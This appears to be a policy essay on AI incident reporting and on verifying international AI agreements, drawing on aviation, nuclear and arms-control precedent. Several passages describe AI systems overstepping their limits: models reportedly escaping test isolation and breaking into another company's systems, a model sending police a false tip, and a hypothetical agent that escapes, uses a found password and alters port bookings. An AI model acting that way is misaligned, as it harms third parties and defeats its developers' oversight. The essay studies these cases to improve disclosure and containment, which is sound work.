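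A company can reasonably keep an event to itself while it decides whether the event counts as an incident, but only for about a day. If it still isn't sure, it should report a suspected incident and correct the report later. If it decides that the event was not an incident, it should write down why, because otherwise nobody outside the company could check the decision unless a whistleblower came forward.

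### Why companies keep quiet

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. Companies also worry that attackers will copy the method and that competitors will use the story to win customers.

Anthropic's experience may have made other companies more nervous. On the day Anthropic contacted the White House task force, the task force's leaders issued a statement about the company's "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They had reason to be angry about the delay. But a company with poor monitoring would never have found the forms, so it would have had nothing to report and no criticism to answer. If governments judge companies by the number of incidents they report, they reward poor monitoring.

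### How aviation gets people to report

After the Dulles crash, the US aviation regulator (the FAA) set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller sends NASA a report that includes their name and phone number. Analysts read it, call the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove the identifying information. They warn the authorities about urgent hazards and put anonymised reports in a public database. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

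The FAA promises not to use these reports against the people who file them. If it learns about the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will waive the penalty if the pilot:

- broke the rule by accident
- sent the report within ten days
- was not involved in a crime or an accident
- has not broken the rules in the previous five years

The promise has limits because a pilot should not be able to escape punishment for flying drunk by reporting it. The promise also affects who files, since people who fear a penalty have the most to gain from a report. The database is therefore good for discovering hazards but poor for measuring how common they are.

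A reporting system like the one NASA runs for pilots would be harder to run for AI. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that build the most advanced models, so readers could often guess which company had written an anonymous report. The organization running the system would have to combine reports from several companies, wait before publishing them, and sometimes publish only the lesson. It could still protect individual engineers, who may be more willing than their employers to describe a mistake.

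The three US agencies invite companies to send information about incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Michael, who is designing the White House's system, works at the Pentagon. The NSA and the Pentagon have the right technical skills, but companies may wonder whether either one wants to fix a flaw or use it, as with the encryption weaknesses. NIST, which doesn't punish anyone, is the better choice to receive reports of near-misses.

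### The American offer of a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise to limit how far a report can be used to penalise whoever made it. The US government has moved quickly towards one. On 14 October, Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described an administration that had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. On 12 November, officials from the White House task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report incidents. The limits would last for 12 months and possibly longer. The officials argued that the older approach to punishing cyber incidents may discourage companies from sharing important information.

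According to Eastland's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026), the aim of easing liability is to get AI companies to report critical incidents. The article quotes an official who asked not to be named because the meeting was not public. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, says that task force members wanted banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force may well have discussed both. The Reuters account mentions no adopted rule or new legal protection, so a company that reported an incident today would be relying on a recommendation that agencies can ignore.

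Even if the agencies follow it, the relief would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Twelve months is also too short if protection ends with the policy, because a company that reports in month 11 could face a penalty in month 13. Protection should depend on when the company reported, and stay in place for that report after the policy ends.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of a cyberattack with each other or with the government. It is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. Even if Congress extends it, it would do little to help a company whose model had sent a false murder tip, because there would be no cyberattack to describe.

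A better model is the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. It keeps a company's report out of court and generally stops regulators from punishing the company on the basis of the report alone. They can still use evidence that they find elsewhere. A safe harbour for AI could work in the same way, with a few conditions:

- the company reports within the deadline and says when the incident began
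- it has already warned the people affected
- it did not cause the incident deliberately or hide evidence
- it fixes the problem, and loses protection if it knowingly lets the same failure happen again
- the people harmed can still claim compensation

The objection to a safe harbour is that companies will report incidents to gain immunity. This risk is serious if the safe harbour covers the incident itself, but much smaller if it covers only the report.

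### Warning the people affected

The people affected by an AI incident should hear about it first, because they can limit the damage. NIST, NSA and CISA use a similar order, listing coordinating with affected parties before notifying the government and informing the public.

The first warning can be short, and the company can send it before it knows the cause. The company should state what the system did and when, which accounts or records it touched, and whom to call. It can withhold other victims' names and technical details the recipient doesn't need. If a company discovered that its model had sent police a false tip, it could explain the problem to them in two sentences.

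The victim of an AI incident sometimes notices it before the developer does. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The victim of such a break-in may not know that the intruder belongs to an AI company running a test. The US guidance therefore asks developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which outsiders can use only if the company publishes its address.

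Police or intelligence agencies may ask the company to delay a warning so that they can watch an attacker. A delay makes sense when a criminal is using the model, but much less sense when the model acted on its own, because there may be nobody to catch. The request should be in writing and give an end date, and the delay should last days rather than weeks. The company should not delay a warning when someone's life or health is at risk.

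### Notifying the government

On 9 October the White House task force told all AI companies that they must "immediately disclose" incidents and repair any harm. It called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties were. It also did not say whether "immediately" means an hour or a week. According to Stan, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting six days later.

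California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

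In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine them for violations. The Act's code of practice, which most of the leading American developers have signed, sets the deadline for a first report at two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Another part of the Act covers incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

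| Rule | Deadline | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US key practices, October 2026 | Voluntary | Whatever the company publishes |
| White House demand, 9 October 2026 | "Immediately" | The task force expects "full transparency" but has set no procedure |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days | No automatic publication |
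| US rule on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure (not yet final) | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Individual reports are exempt from freedom of information requests |

The infrastructure rule in the last row shows how long a firm reporting deadline can take to come into force. Congress passed the law behind it in 2022. In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that CISA expected to finish it by September, but in November the rule was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

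California and the EU both require companies to report incidents to the government rather than the public. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and the state's annual summary will be anonymised, so Californians may learn how many critical incidents there were but not which products were involved. This secrecy is sensible while a flaw remains unfixed but hard to justify once it has been fixed.

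Governments want incident reports for different reasons, which call for different deadlines. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting to public policy purposes. To stop an incident from spreading, officials need a few facts within a day, even if some turn out to be wrong. To work out which safeguards fail most often, they need complete and accurate reports, which may take months. A single 15-day deadline is too late for stopping the spread and too early for a complete report. The EU code handles this better by asking for a short report first and the details later.

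It must also be clear who reports an incident. One incident might involve one company's model, another's software and a third's staff, and each company may assume that another has told the government. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants and lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities as unfinished work. Until governments settle this, the safest rule is that every company that knows about an incident should report it, even if that produces duplicates.

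The company should withhold very little from its own government. It should share the model's name, the logs and the cause of the failure as soon as it has them. It can leave out customers' private data and training methods unrelated to the failure.

### Notifying other governments

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff there at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Moscow announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

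Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl disaster. If an accident may spread dangerous radiation across a border, the country where it happens must "forthwith" notify the countries that could be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. That country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and send further details as they become available. Every member also names a contact point, and the agency keeps its own open around the clock.

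Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, countries that receive information about an accident may use it freely unless the sender provided it in confidence. This is a good default for AI, because a government that receives a warning usually has to pass it on to hospitals, banks or power companies. The convention's main weakness is that the country with the accident decides whether it is serious enough to report. Neighbouring countries can detect radiation themselves, but they may be unable to tell that a strange login came from an escaped AI agent.

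Nuclear regulators also share less urgent lessons through a restricted database, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. Members submit roughly 80 reports a year, each explaining what caused an event and what the plant changed. The public cannot read the reports, but the system's organisers publish a summary of the lessons every few years. Members submit far fewer reports than aviation's 100,000 because they choose events that other countries could learn from.

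A system for reporting AI incidents could start in the Network, whose founding statement does not mention incidents. Members could warn each other within a day if an incident might affect another country, and send a fuller account once they know the cause. The Paris Declaration's signatories have also promised to work on incident reporting, so the two groups should agree on a single reporting form.

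### The incident channel between the United States and China

Rival governments gain the most from being warned about an AI incident, although they have the least reason to trust the warning. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government then published its own account.

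*Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on the channel. It describes the separate AI dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with "the next round" in November, which implies an earlier round. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and US negotiators had already discussed AI that month during trade consultations.

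The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. Public statements do not specify how serious an incident has to be, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). ABC News reported that the two countries' leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An incident involving a military AI system could therefore fall under either arrangement.

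It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the US and China had launched an AI dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Six days later, EconoTimes still described the talks as due.

The two governments should keep the phone numbers, the names of duty officers and the messages confidential. They could safely publish which agency answers on each side and the general types of incident that require a warning. The drawback of publishing the types is that a government could keep quiet about an incident just below the threshold. But without a threshold, the other side couldn't tell whether a government that stayed silent had no incident to report or had decided not to call.

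A channel for reporting AI incidents works only if somebody answers and the warning reaches the right people. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Norway told Russia about a scientific rocket before launching it in 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who briefly treated the rocket as a possible missile attack. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line and had its operators test it every hour. The AI channel needs regular tests too, preferably including routine messages about minor incidents, so that its first use does not come during a crisis.

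A government that receives a warning may still not believe it. Suppose an AI agent running on Chinese computers attacks American banks, and Beijing says the agent escaped during a test. Beijing could be telling the truth or covering up a deliberate attack.

In a hypothetical example, American officials initially think there is a 20% chance that the attack is an accident. They expect China to send a warning in 80% of accidents and a false warning in 20% of deliberate attacks. The probability of an accident with a warning is then 16% (80% of 20%), the same as the probability of a deliberate attack with a false warning (20% of 80%). If officials receive a warning, they should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 20% to 50%.

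The warning could include the agent's server addresses and passwords, which would let the banks shut it out. A deliberate attacker would be far less willing to give these away. If only 2% of deliberate attacks came with such a warning, the probability of an attack with a false warning would fall to 1.6%, and officials should consider an accident about 91% likely.

A warning is most believable when it contains information that the recipient can check and use, and that a liar would not want to share. It doesn't have to include the model's weights or design. Admitting fault also helps, because governments seldom invent embarrassing failures of their own.

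### Telling the public

Under international aviation rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally investigates, and sends the other countries involved a preliminary report within 30 days. It should publish a final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise publish an update on each anniversary of the crash. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, so the report does not assign blame. Investigators normally keep witness statements and cockpit voice recordings confidential, except for the passages needed to explain the crash. In the United States, people suing for damages cannot use the accident board's final report as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual findings.

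Companies should be able to report AI near-misses confidentially, but the public should get a full account of any incident that caused serious harm. Voluntary disclosure is a weak substitute because the company chooses which incidents to describe and how.

The public also needs to know how serious an incident was. Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials can give a rating without revealing anything about the plant's security. But early ratings can be badly wrong. In March 2011 Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4. It raised the rating to 5 six days later, but did not raise it to 7, the same level as Chernobyl, until a month after the tsunami. An early rating of an AI incident should include a range of possible levels and a date for the next review.

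Publication can usually wait until the victims have been warned and a repair is available, but it should not wait indefinitely for the repair. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, and the same limit would suit most AI incidents. If the flaw is still dangerous after 90 days, the company can withhold the details of how it works and publish the rest.

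### An incident in two countries

Suppose a company in country A is testing an AI agent that books freight. On 1 March the agent escapes from its test environment through a flaw in a widely used gateway program. It logs in to a port operator's system in country B with a password it found online and changes 400 container bookings, some for refrigerated medicines. The company notices on 8 March and shuts the agent down. The deadlines below run from 8 March.

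| Audience | After 24 hours | After 15 days | After 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Port operator | The 400 booking numbers, the account used and a contact | The cause, and how to check for other changes | The full findings about its own systems |
| Country A's government | What happened, when it began, and that the agent has stopped | Full report with logs | Evidence that the repair works |
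| Country B's government | The same first report | The same report without unrelated trade secrets | The same evidence |
| Maker of the gateway program | Full details of the flaw | Test results for its update | Advance copy of the public report |
| Other AI developers | A warning to restrict the program | The update, and how the agent escaped in general terms | Technical account |
| Other governments | A warning to look for unexplained booking changes | Short summary and severity rating | Public report |
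| Public | That some deliveries may be late because of a computer fault | The company's name, what the agent did, and both March dates | Full report without passwords, personal data or attack steps that still work |

On the first day, the public does not learn that an AI agent was responsible. Withholding this is acceptable for a few days while other companies protect themselves, as long as nobody gives a false explanation. But the port should immediately call the hospitals expecting the medicines and tell them which deliveries are affected. The hospitals can replace these without knowing the cause.

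When country A tells country B about an AI incident, B needs permission to warn its own hospitals and ports without asking A each time. The two governments should agree on this before any incident, because the official in A who would approve a warning may be asleep or may want to protect the company involved. The warning to other developers can carry a Traffic Light Protocol label showing how far they may share it.

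If company A were in California, SB 53 might not require it to report any of this, because nobody was hurt and the agent may not have deceived its developer. If country B were in the EU and the code of practice covered the test model, the company would probably have five days to make a first report, or two if the damage to the port's operations was serious and irreversible. Neither rule would have helped the port in the week before 8 March, when it was loading the wrong containers and had nobody to ask why.

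## How rivals can check compliance without exposing secrets

A warning about an AI incident can be useful even if the recipient can't verify it, but an unverified promise to limit AI is much less useful because a government that broke it would hide the fact. Rivals therefore want to check each other's compliance, but an inspector with enough access to detect cheating can usually also see other things the country wants to keep secret.

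### Why restraint needs monitoring, and why monitoring is risky

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of two states. One could acquire a new weapon, and its rival could respond by building more weapons or by attacking. Both would save money, and perhaps avoid a war, by agreeing on restraint. The model shows why they may fail to do so:

1. Without a deal, the first state arms, because greater strength would win it better terms in later disputes. Its rival either puts up with this or pays for a response.
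2. A deal rewards the first state for holding back. That state could take the reward and arm in secret, so its rival must have a good enough chance of catching it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
3. If the rival's own spies and satellites provide that chance, the deal needs no inspections. Otherwise the first state has to let inspectors in or hand over information.
4. This access may also show the rival which targets to hit, or how weak the state's forces are. The rival must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. This is the security requirement.

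In the transparency–security trade-off, the transparency requirement sets a minimum level of access for inspectors, and the security requirement sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, because any inspection scheme will be too weak for one side or too dangerous for the other.

The minimum amount of monitoring depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons make much less difference to a state that already has 100. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could keep adding inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Making inspections reveal fewer secrets is therefore as useful as making them detect more cheating.

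The model assumes that each side knows what the other stands to gain, which is doubtful for AI. Governments disagree about whether a few months' lead would matter a little or be decisive.

### An illustration in numbers

This example is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, and its numbers are invented. A state gains 40 units from cheating if nobody notices and loses 60 if its rival catches it. With a 40% chance of detection, the expected gain (60% of 40) and the expected loss (40% of 60) are both 24, so the state benefits from cheating on average only if the chance of detection is below 40%.

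Suppose that inspections good enough to reach 40% would expose secrets worth 25 to the inspected state, and that restraint saves it 20. The state would lose 5 by agreeing, so it would not sign. If negotiators can make the same check while exposing secrets worth only 10, the state gains 10 and can sign.

Better intelligence also reduces how much cheating inspectors need to catch. If the rival's satellites would already catch 25% of cheating, inspectors need to catch only a fifth of the rest to bring the total to 40%. The total would have to reach 70% if successful cheating were worth 140 instead of 40.

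### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Saddam Hussein still obstructed the inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that he did so to protect himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the weapons without learning about his security. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

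Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, since a government that wanted Saddam gone might have doubted even a perfect inspection. But the case does show that a government's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating when the inspectors' own governments are trying to overthrow it.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore did not provide for inspections. A limit on air forces would have needed them, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Britain objected to inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were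 dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. A government today might be just as anxious to hide a shortage of AI chips.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in 1972, by which time satellites could monitor launch sites without anyone's permission. Medium-range missiles were harder to watch because their launchers could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories.

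The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem of checking compliance without exposing secrets in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 by limiting what inspectors would see. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains. American officials devised a sensor for one missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, take this as evidence that a government's view of how much secrecy it needs can change.

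These three periods account for almost two-fifths of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, which makes the trade-off important. But this share does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. States often arm because they want an advantage, and better inspections would not change that.

Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, and called this a political choice. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that some of these agreements, like the naval treaties, needed no formal checks because spying was enough.

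### Why some technologies are easier to limit

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, use two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. The first is how easily an outsider can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, which determines how much access inspectors need. The second is how widely armies and businesses use the technology for other things, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

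| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: the best prospects for a deal | Warships and tanks: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections tightly |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants: states accept intrusive inspections, which reveal little else | Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: hardly any working agreements |

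Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to belong with drones and cyber weapons. A military model can look just like a civilian one, and armies and companies will use AI for almost everything.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is slightly more hopeful about checking the computers that train AI models. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs a lot of electricity and cooling, so it is fairly easy to find. However, the same cluster may serve both a chatbot company and an intelligence agency. A limit on very large training runs would therefore be easier to check than a limit on military AI, but inspectors could still see a lot that they have no need to know.

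### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the American government wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, but the number of inspections came to symbolize the whole dispute.

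Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. If there had been 100 unexplained tremors a year, inspectors choosing at random would have visited 3% or 7% of them, and a state that hid a single test would probably have escaped detection either way. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would have improved the odds under both proposals. The disagreement was over how much doubt Washington would accept and how much spying Moscow would risk.

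The treaty the two governments signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections, and both countries continued them for more than 25 years. Negotiators on AI may also end up limiting only what they can check. If so, governments will probably move their most sensitive work into whatever the agreement leaves out.

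Later negotiators had better technical advice. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 used many of its ideas. Daley wants similar joint tests for AI, but in much shorter cycles.

### What New START kept confidential

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It gave different amounts of information to different audiences:

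- The public could see the totals for each country's warheads, missiles and bombers. Defense Daily's *Updated New START Data Shows Steady Arsenal Cuts, Russian Warhead Uptick* reported one of these releases.
- The other government also learned how many warheads were on each missile and where the missiles were. The treaty barred both sides from publishing exact coordinates and site plans.
- Nobody outside the owner's government saw the design of a warhead.

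Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year and could carry out up to 18 inspections annually, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* In some inspections, inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. A count was enough because the treaty limited the number of warheads.

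Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*). Russia had offered to respect the numerical limits for another year without verification. President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but had apparently not replied by the deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Regular inspections would have given the United States a much better idea of whether it had.

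### Managed access in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The host normally has to let the inspectors in, but may limit what they see. Under these rules on managed access, it can:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment and log off computers
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present
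- let inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter, up to an agreed number

If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.

Choosing buildings at random allows a serious check while keeping most of a site closed. If a site has 20 buildings and inspectors may enter eight chosen at random, they have a 40% chance of finding a forbidden workshop hidden in one of the 20. That chance would be enough to deter cheating in the earlier illustration, and the other 12 buildings would stay private.

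In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member demanded an inspection of a suspicious site, so there is little evidence of how well such inspections would work in a real dispute. The convention's organisation has carried out thousands of routine inspections, with strict rules for storing confidential data. But the procedure for suspicious sites would need changes for AI, because the host has up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to give them access. Chemicals may leave traces for much longer than that, whereas a data centre's staff could delete its records in minutes. An AI agreement would need records that the operator could not erase unnoticed.

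### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Counting covered warheads does not prove they are real. A state that promised to destroy 100 warheads could hand over dummies and keep the originals. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of revealing secret designs has prevented the practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty years.

One solution is a machine that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. But the inspector may worry that the host has rigged the light, and the host may worry that the inspector can secretly read the measurements. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by confirming a claim without revealing anything else. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles.

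Alice has two bags containing the same number of marbles. She wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a new random number for each pair and pouring that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair hold the same number. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, so do the bags, but Bob can't work out how many marbles the bags held because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

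In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three researchers presented a design for warheads that uses neutrons instead of marbles:

1. The host privately records how neutrons pass through a reference warhead, and loads the negative of that image onto sets of detectors.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the item under test.
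3. Neutrons pass through each object and add a positive image to the negative. If the item matches the reference, the two images cancel out and every detector shows the same total.

A host with a dummy warhead could prepare a negative to match it, but the inspector would have a 50% chance of using that negative with the real warhead, which would expose the trick. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. The 2014 study tested the method only through calculations, which showed that it could detect missing material without revealing the warhead's design.

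Two years later, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reported a laboratory test of it. The researchers used 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead, hid them under a black cover and fired neutrons through them. Seven detectors recorded the neutrons as bubbles in a gel. The researchers tested one arrangement of cubes that matched the reference and four that did not, ten times each.

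| Arrangement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Identical to the reference | Close to the expected total of 1,191 bubbles in each detector |
| Left and right swapped | Clearly different |
| One steel cube added | Clearly different |
| One steel cube removed | Clearly different |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | Probably different |

For the aluminium replacement, chance alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time. Philippe and colleagues suggested a stricter test or more repetitions for differences this small. The experiment shows that the physics works on simple objects, but it used no nuclear material and tested only one angle and one neutron energy.

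In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, who work at or with the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, found more basic problems with the design. The test shows only that the items match, so a set of empty containers would pass. Inspectors therefore need one warhead they already trust, perhaps taken from a missile of their choosing, and they have to keep track of it between tests. A failed test also reveals part of the secret image, and an honest host could fail because the warhead was slightly misaligned.

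Marleau and colleagues still valued having the inspector choose at random at the last minute, and thought this could be useful with other detectors too. It would also be the easiest part of the design to adapt for AI.

### What chip records could prove

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI training. Daley considers what such an agreement might look like if both countries wanted to avoid surprises. Each would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing, and a jointly governed technical body would compare the declarations with records from the chips.

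*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a possible limit on the total number of calculations in a run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful calculations per second will complete about 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in 30 days. If the limit is twice that, records of the number of chips, their speed and their hours of use could prove that the run was within it.

Chip records could also support more detailed claims. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists claims about how much computing a developer used, what data it trained on, some of its training methods, and certain operations it did not perform. A developer could identify the data with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. But a rival could also learn something unrelated to compliance from each type of record.

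| Record | What it could help to prove | What else a rival might learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip inventory | The most computing a country could use | Shortages, and how quickly it could expand a military project |
| Calculations per run | The run stayed within the limit | The size and timing of a company's experiments |
| Hashes of training data | The developer used the data it declared | Whether it used a particular file that the rival also has |
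| Network traffic | Which chips worked together | How the company organises a large training run |
| Power use | How busy the chips were | Breakdowns, and periods of urgent work |

Some of the necessary technology exists. Nvidia's H100 chip can sign statements about the software it is running, using secret keys added during manufacture. Cloud companies use such features to reassure customers, but a government with physical control of the chip could attack it in ways a customer could not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the remaining gap substantial but narrowing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

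### How better monitoring could prevent a deal

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. Software that detects a forbidden training run may also work out a laboratory's schedule from the same records, and a rival can store those records and analyse them later with better AI. The monitored state therefore hands over less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the monitored state even more worried about spying. Vaynman had already warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that new monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier.

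The earlier illustration shows how this could happen. Managed access gave a 40% chance of detection and exposed secrets worth 10. Suppose new software raises the chance of detection to 60% but also the value of the exposed secrets to 22. Restraint still saves only 20, so the deal is no longer worthwhile.

The monitored state could respond by providing fewer records. If half the records now give a 40% chance of detection and expose secrets worth 11, the deal is almost as good as before. Better software therefore prevents a deal only if it helps the rival find secrets in the records more than it helps the rival find cheating, or if the rival insists on stricter checks just because they are now possible.

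Daley has reason to expect that insistence. In the debate over a complete nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, yet some treated any chance of it as a reason to reject the treaty. Opponents of an AI agreement will easily find similar loopholes. The best defence is to agree on how likely detection must be before anyone proposes a particular method of cheating.

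The history of satellites is more encouraging, since better monitoring made the 1972 missile limits possible. But countries could use satellites without the other side's permission. A state can refuse to supply chip records, so it has to believe they will not reveal too much before it will share them.

Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the monitored state check what the other side collected and kept. He mentions recent work that reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but thinks the approach is unproven for a whole agreement against a hostile government. He also doubts that the leading country would accept monitoring if it expected a small lead in AI to become permanent.

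### Designs that reveal less

Several technical researchers think the problem is manageable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still found that verification may be workable. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

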